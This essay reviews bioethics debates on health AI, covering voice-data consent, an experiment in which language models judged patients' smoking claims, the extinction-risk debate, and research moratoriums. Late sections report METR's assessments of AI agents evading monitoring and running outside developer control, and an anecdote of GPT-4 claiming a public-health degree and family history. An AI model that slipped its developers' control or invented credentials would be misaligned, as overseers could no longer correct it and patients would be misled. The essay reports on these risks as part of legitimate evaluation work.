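Clinics are starting to record speech all day with AI scribes, which listen to appointments and write the doctor's notes. Salvi Cruz and colleagues report that developers are turning these scribes into systems that could also detect signs of disease. A patient who agrees to let software take notes has not clearly agreed to be screened for depression.

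The four Bridge2AI projects handled consent and access very differently. Most details in the table come from Clayton and colleagues, but those on the public voice data come from Bridge2AI's *VOICE (GPT-5 Synthesized)*, a datasheet that an AI model compiled.

| Project | Consent from each person | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Yes | Public releases contain spectrograms (pictures of sound) and other measurements, without the raw audio |
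| AI-READI (diabetes) | Yes | Registered users can download a watermarked copy for diabetes research; a committee reviews other uses and requests for sensitive data |
| CHoRUS (hospital records) | No | Researchers must analyse the data in the project's own cloud system and cannot download them |
| Cell Maps for AI | No | Open to anyone |

The records of CHoRUS patients, who never agreed to take part, are more tightly controlled than those of the diabetes volunteers. This arrangement is close to what Evans recommended. Asking everyone for consent could have made the hospital data less representative, because some groups agree to research less often than others.

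### Can a careful design bind later users?

Anibal, Gunkel and colleagues (2024) used the voice project's recordings to show how somebody might misuse voice AI. Their paper, *The doctor will polygraph you now*, imagines a health system that checks whether patients are telling the truth. Bélisle-Pipon and Bensoussan are co-authors, but Ravitsky is not. Such a system is plausible, since other researchers had already trained a model to detect smokers from the recorded phone calls of people applying for life insurance.

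The team started with 44 patients who had a voice or breathing disorder and had never smoked, and picked the 17 whose voices were most abnormal. To protect these patients, the team used a language model on its own computers to invent three similar sets of voice measurements for each, 51 in all. The team then gave each set to other language models, stated that the patient had never smoked, and asked whether the patient was a smoker. In some trials, the prompt added that another AI system was 95% sure the patient smoked. It also disclosed that system's poor record: about a third of the men it labelled as smokers did not smoke.

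Anibal and colleagues found signs that the models favoured the measurements and the other system's conclusion over what patients said. The experiment was small and artificial, and a real clinic would know more about its patients. But the patients' illnesses explained their voices, so labelling them smokers would in effect have meant accusing them of lying because they were sick. Anibal and colleagues argue that doubting patients in this way is disrespectful even when the model is right, and that anyone who wants to do so should have to show a substantial benefit to the patients themselves.

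Good intentions at the design stage would not prevent such a use. Clayton and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably enforce data use agreements. Databases often lack the staff and legal means to monitor users, and temporarily suspending a user's access is a weak deterrent. Neither the main US health privacy law nor the federal rules on research let people sue over privacy breaches that harm them, though some states have begun to allow such suits.

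Defenders of early ethics work can reply that some design choices restrict what people can do without relying on a contract. Nobody can clone a voice from a recording they never received, and CHoRUS users cannot pass on files they cannot download. These limits also restrict research, since a researcher without the audio cannot test a new way of analysing it. Nor do they prevent every leak, because a model can memorise parts of its training data and reveal them outside the system. Even so, a technical limit is more dependable than a promise, and it is much easier to impose before the data have been widely shared.

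### Ethicists inside the project

An ethicist who works for a project has reasons to judge it leniently. The NIH has funded ethics research alongside its large science programs since the Human Genome Project, and critics say that the ethicists often arrive too late, have little power and end up making it easier for the science to go ahead. The voice survey is a small example of the problem, because Bridge2AI paid its authors and they surveyed people at Bridge2AI's own meeting.

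Pacia and colleagues argue that ethicists should work inside projects, reasoning with scientists from an early stage. Their own group includes scientists such as Emma Lundberg, a cell biologist on the Cell Maps project. The main advantage is timing. An outside critic may be freer to say that a dataset leaves out people with strong accents, but usually says so after the recruitment money has been spent.

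The Bridge2AI papers partly support both sides. Project members published warnings about ethics washing, weak enforcement and the limits of consent, so their funding did not silence them. However, most of the criticism concerns laws, funders and research in general. The papers seldom describe decisions that the ethicists changed or unsuccessfully opposed, so outsiders can't tell how much influence the ethicists had. Projects could publish the ethicists' objections and the scientists' answers, and have someone they do not pay review them.

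### Does the method improve anything?

Most research on value-sensitive design in health AI concerns what people value. *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, a narrative review, describes interviews about AI diagnosis of rare diseases, in which Hallowell and colleagues found that trust between patients and their clinicians was key to whether people would accept the technology. In another study, by Helenason and colleagues, primary care doctors tried a simulated tool for detecting melanoma and explained why they might not trust it. Designers can learn a lot from such work, but interviews cannot establish whether acting on the answers makes patients better off.

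Some of these practices, including consent, can be defended without that proof. Researchers owe people an honest explanation of what will happen to their voices, whether or not it improves a diagnosis. But Nebeker and colleagues also say that ethical practices can improve data quality and, ultimately, health. They don't test those claims in their paper, a conceptual study that stops before anyone builds a model.

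Researchers could test this by comparing voice tools built from carefully balanced recordings with tools built from whatever recordings were available, and counting the missed diagnoses in each accent and age group. The researchers who found the cost-proxy fault did something similar when they checked an algorithm's scores against patients' later health. The voice project would have to test products that other people make from its data, and it has little power to make them cooperate.

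## Do warnings about human extinction distract from harms in health care?

Balanced recordings, independent reviewers and follow-up tests all cost money, so someone has to consider them important enough to fund. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Ravitsky and their colleagues argue that talk of human extinction draws attention away from problems of this kind. They also argue that present harms, and a fair division of AI's benefits, deserve more weight than the debate gives them. This moral claim could be right even if the factual claim about attention is wrong.

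Ravitsky and her co-authors do not dismiss the risk of extinction, and they conclude by asking for an approach that "takes X-Risk seriously alongside other urgent ethics concerns". But the fable that frames their article suggests a stronger criticism of extinction warnings, because the only danger in it is panic. A fruit falls on a hare's head, the hare decides that the earth is ending, and the other animals stampede after it until a lion tells them not to be afraid.

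Jecker and colleagues write more bluntly in their blog post that catastrophising "sells too well", and that the remedy for AI's harms is to work with the people it leaves behind rather than focus on the distant future.

### The definition and the fourfold table

The article takes its definition of X-Risk from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. The definition covers permanent, drastic damage as well as extinction, and the authors admit that it is vague about how severe or probable the threat must be. It still excludes events such as a war that killed 100 million people, which would be among the worst in history but from which humanity could recover.

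They then sort the risks and benefits into four groups.

| Example | From AI? | X-Risk? | What the authors advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| An autonomous AI system able to wipe out humanity | Yes | Yes | Take it seriously, without assuming that longtermism is the best response |
| Nuclear weapons, drug-resistant microbes, pandemics, climate change | No, though AI may affect them | Yes | Take them seriously, study how they interact, build international solidarity |
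| Algorithmic bias, hallucinations, displaced creative work, misinformation, threats to privacy | Yes | No | Attend to vulnerable groups and develop robust governance |
| "X-Benefits", such as much faster drug development | Yes | No | Weigh them against the X-Risks |

Many of the examples in the last two rows come from medicine. The harmful ones include a preliminary study's finding that GPT-4, a model behind ChatGPT, changed its diagnoses and treatment advice with the patient's race, ethnicity or gender. When somebody asked GPT-4 how it had learned so much about the diabetes drug metformin, its answer mentioned having a master's degree in public health and a family history of diabetes. A patient could easily give more weight to advice that seemed to come from experience.

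DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins accurately in 2020, which may speed up drug discovery because most drugs work by binding to proteins. Researchers used AI to find two new antibiotics, halicin in 2020 and abaucin in 2023. AI can also flag high-risk scans that radiologists might miss, and help people with devastating diseases communicate by decoding their brain activity. These are good reasons to want AI in medicine, but most of them are not on the scale of extinction, so the term "X-Benefits" overstates them. The antibiotics fit the term best, because they kill some resistant bacteria and Ravitsky and her co-authors count drug resistance as an X-Risk.

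### Is AI the likelier threat?

Jecker and colleagues call it "a plausible assumption" that the other threats are at least as likely as AI to become existential. They offer no estimates, and the philosopher Toby Ord, whom they quote, disagrees. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, 1 in 1,000 for climate change and 1 in 10 for AI whose aims conflict with ours. Ord's numbers are personal judgments that readers may reject, but Jecker and colleagues need to defend their assumption too.

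Several of the article's examples don't meet its own definition of existential risk. Weapons that kill millions and weather that destroys whole communities are probably more likely than a takeover by AI, but humanity could survive them.

Ravitsky and her co-authors infer from this assumption that it would be inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about nuclear weapons or climate change. That may be so, but a government could also remove the inconsistency by doing more about nuclear weapons. They add that discussions of AI X-Risk seldom mention the other threats. But the best-known warning, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which they quote, puts extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

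In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, was criticising an editorial in *Nature*, but the principle applies to this debate too. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 and killed seven people, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought the real figure was about 1 in 100. For AI that might kill everyone, Price suggests a crude upper limit on the risk of 1 in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight.

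Anyone could use this reasoning to stop any project by describing a terrible enough outcome. Price accepts this objection but replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

Jecker and colleagues themselves show why a precise estimate is unnecessary. They recommend a formula from hazard analysis:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

In their account, a culture of safety reduces the hazard, building safety in early reduces exposure, and preparing for crises reduces vulnerability. Halving all three would cut the risk to an eighth of its original level, whatever that level was. This passage is one of the most useful in the article, but it is in some tension with the complaint that nobody knows the odds.

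### Who gives the warnings?

The article then criticizes the people who warn of extinction. AI companies profit from AI, so relying on them for ethical guidance creates a conflict of interest. The article cites a Stanford report finding that writers with industry ties produced 71% more publications on AI ethics than academics did between 2014 and 2022. In a University of Washington press release about the article, *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, Jecker adds that most people in the industry need not worry that a biased algorithm will cost them a job, a loan or parole. This probably makes them less likely to notice such harms.

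A company's financial motive doesn't show whether its warnings are true, because it might exaggerate the danger of its product to make it seem powerful or play it down to avoid regulation. Some warnings also come from people who don't sell AI. The BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D* describes a 2023 article in which doctors called some kinds of AI an "existential threat to humanity" and asked for a moratorium on research until governments regulated it.

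Paolo Corsico, who wrote one of the published commentaries on the article, notes that journals print declarations of interest because readers are entitled to know who is arguing, and that journals often hide authors' names from peer reviewers. Both practices make sense, because an interest is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but the check has to concern the claim itself. The article's argument works better as a case for independent oversight, since a company should not judge its own product.

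### Longtermism and the people alive now

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. It is closely linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use the best available evidence to do as much good as possible. Longtermists argue that preventing extinction could matter more than almost anything else, because if humanity survives, far more people will live in the future than are alive today.

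Jecker and colleagues reply that longtermism can justify sacrificing people who are badly off now. They object that a small group, typically young, white, male and university-educated, claims to speak for all humanity. They also argue that longtermism rests on utilitarianism, which counts everyone's well-being impartially, whereas many non-Western traditions begin with a person's ties to others. The African ethic of ubuntu, for example, permits some partiality towards people close to us.

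The demographic objection has the same limit as the one about motives. The appeal to other traditions is stronger, because an ethic meant for all humanity ought to answer them, but those traditions don't clearly favour present people over future ones. The authors cite the philosopher Kevin Behrens, who finds that African thought tends to treat past, present and future generations as one community. People who hold that view have their own reason to fear extinction.

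The weakest step in Jecker and colleagues' argument concerns people who will never be born. William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, compares longtermism to the work of abolitionists and feminists, which succeeded decades after their deaths. Jecker and colleagues answer that those campaigners confronted the injustices of their own time, while people who never exist because AI has destroyed humanity "are not wronged by never having existed". Many philosophers would agree, but an AI that destroyed humanity would also kill the about eight billion people who already exist.

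Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes the two issues as Going Extinct, the process, and Being Extinct, the state that follows. Kellis and Torres (2025), in *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?*, describe rival views of what makes extinction bad. On an equivalence view, all the harm lies in how extinction happens, especially the suffering and deaths. On a further-loss view, the loss of everything that would have come after also counts. The remark about people who never exist is an objection only to counting this further loss. Torres is not defending longtermism, having called it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

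Arithmetic makes the same point. If *p* is the probability of extinction, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is

*p* × 8 billion.

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, that comes to 8 million people, not counting future generations. The figure is only as reliable as the guess for *p*, but it shows that concern about extinction does not depend on longtermism. *Ethics of existential risk*, a reference entry for effective altruists, lists Ord's five moral foundations for reducing existential risk, one of which is the present.

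### The commentaries and the reply

PhilArchive, an online index of philosophy, lists five of the commentaries that the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published, and most are sympathetic. Tumilty (2024), in *A Sleight of Hand*, accuses longtermists of letting abstract, uncertain benefits for an infinite group outweigh concrete harms to living people, often in ways that serve their own status and profits. The objection about infinity is a good one, because if the future is large enough, even a minute chance of saving it will outweigh any suffering today. But this objection has much less force against a calculation that counts only the eight billion people alive now.

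Leonard Fleck agrees that X-Risk is a distraction, and calls it a dangerous one in health care, where AI already raises urgent questions of justice. In his title, he asks whether AI-based limits on care for the terminally ill would be "just, or just stingy". Hongnan Ye argues that medicine must address health inequities whether or not anyone develops more powerful AI. Ye's version of the moral claim is easier to defend than the original because it doesn't depend on X-Risk having distracted anyone.

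Aorigele Bao and Yi Zeng think X-Risk attracts publicity but not a matching share of money or practical work. If they are right, it is unlikely to have taken much money from anything else. They would use the publicity to interest people in AI ethics more broadly.

Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024) offer a compromise in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity*. They warn that extreme longtermism might permit people to neglect or even harm much of humanity for the sake of those who might live later. But they also think that future people matter, and propose a "multigenerational bioethics" that draws on several ethical traditions and considers both present and future people. It is hard to decide what to do when the two groups compete for the same budget.

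In *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)*, Jecker and colleagues accepted many of the commentators' points and wrote that these had alerted them to concerns they had not considered. Their title still presents X-Risk and present justice as competing concerns, and they focused on the tension between the two, which Corsico sees as part of a broader shift in bioethics.

### Does one worry crowd out the other?

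Researchers can test whether warnings about extinction compete with AI's immediate harms for people's attention. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

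Each participant was in one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as an existential threat, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

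As intended, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. The *P* value, which the researchers corrected for the large number of tests, measures how easily chance could produce a change that large.

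| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Corrected *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are the opposite of what distraction would produce. The seventh, a fall in how much people thought immediate harms would matter, narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level and did not recur in the larger third study. In every group of that study, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Hoes said in a University of Zurich news release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

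Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested what readers thought a few minutes after reading. Their participants were members of the public, not hospital managers, and they did not study editors, legislators or funders, who may have to choose between the two subjects. An editor who runs a story about extinction may have to drop one about a biased hospital algorithm, which readers then won't see. A legislator with one afternoon for a hearing, or a foundation with one grant to give, may face the same choice.

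The public record on those decisions is mixed. Of the four discussions of risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three dealt with matters related to existential risk and one with democracy, rights and fairness. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Its 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years. None of this concerns health budgets or shows what would have happened without the warnings.

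Warnings about extinction may even be a poor way to hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such campaigns have not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that public concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of the authors work for organisations that try to influence public debate on AI, so they have a practical interest in which messages succeed. Their account is closer to Bao and Zeng's than to the image of a stampede.

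### Evidence about the risk since 2024

Jecker and colleagues wrote that forecasts of existential risk from AI "cannot draw on empirical evidence". In support, they quoted a 2008 chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that there were no actuarial statistics on AI catastrophes as there are for asteroid strikes. There still are none, but researchers can now study whether AI systems take steps that might lead to a catastrophe, such as evading the people monitoring them.

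METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, with the companies' cooperation. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the assessment, which covered the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents run outside their developer's control. In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough, but it also called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

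This is empirical evidence, though it does not give a probability of extinction. It does not support the view that the subject is too speculative to study. It does partly support what Ravitsky and her co-authors argue about conflicts of interest, because a company assessed its own product and outsiders found that its case did not fully support its conclusion.

People who want to slow AI down have also made more specific proposals. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training, but he opposed a general pause. According to Axios (December 2026), the presidential adviser David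 Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. Whether he is right depends on what the rules would do.

### Moratoriums in genetics and AI

Geneticists have argued about pausing research for half a century. In the 1970s, biologists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules for resuming them. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, attributes the success of that ban to a two-step strategy of containment, and argues that scientists cannot transfer this strategy to the editing of human embryos. A laboratory can seal bacteria in or use strains too weak to survive outside, but it cannot contain a child born from an edited embryo or the genes that the child later passes on.

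The pause proposed for embryos was therefore different. Reints (2019), in *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing*, reports that 18 scientists and ethicists asked governments to declare that for about five years they would not allow anyone to create genetically modified children. The limit is fairly clear, because a clinic either transfers an edited embryo to a womb or doesn't.

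In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with existential risk (X-Risk), asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. That limit is hard to apply because developers may not know how powerful a system is until they have trained it. Blue and Hogan (2024) compare the institute's approach with the Asilomar model. The institute held an invitation-only conference that produced a set of principles, then called for a temporary pause to give experts time to write rules. Blue and Hogan argue that the institute also copied the model's faults. They criticize regulation led by experts, much as Jecker and colleagues object to letting technology leaders run the debate.

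AI falls somewhere between the bacteria and the child. A company can keep a model on its own servers, and METR's pilot partly tested how well this containment works. Once the company releases the model for download, anyone can copy it, and a moratorium can't recall the copies.

Jecker and colleagues point out that a pause could also harm patients. They concede that longtermists could allow narrow AI while halting the most advanced systems, but doubt that anyone could tell in practice which research was dangerous. Their own examples suggest that the distinction is workable in some cases. AlphaFold and the models that found halicin and abaucin were specialised tools, so a halt to general-purpose models more powerful than GPT-4 would not have prevented any of them. Such a halt would probably do more harm now that doctors use general models every day and those models compete with tools made for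 clinicians.
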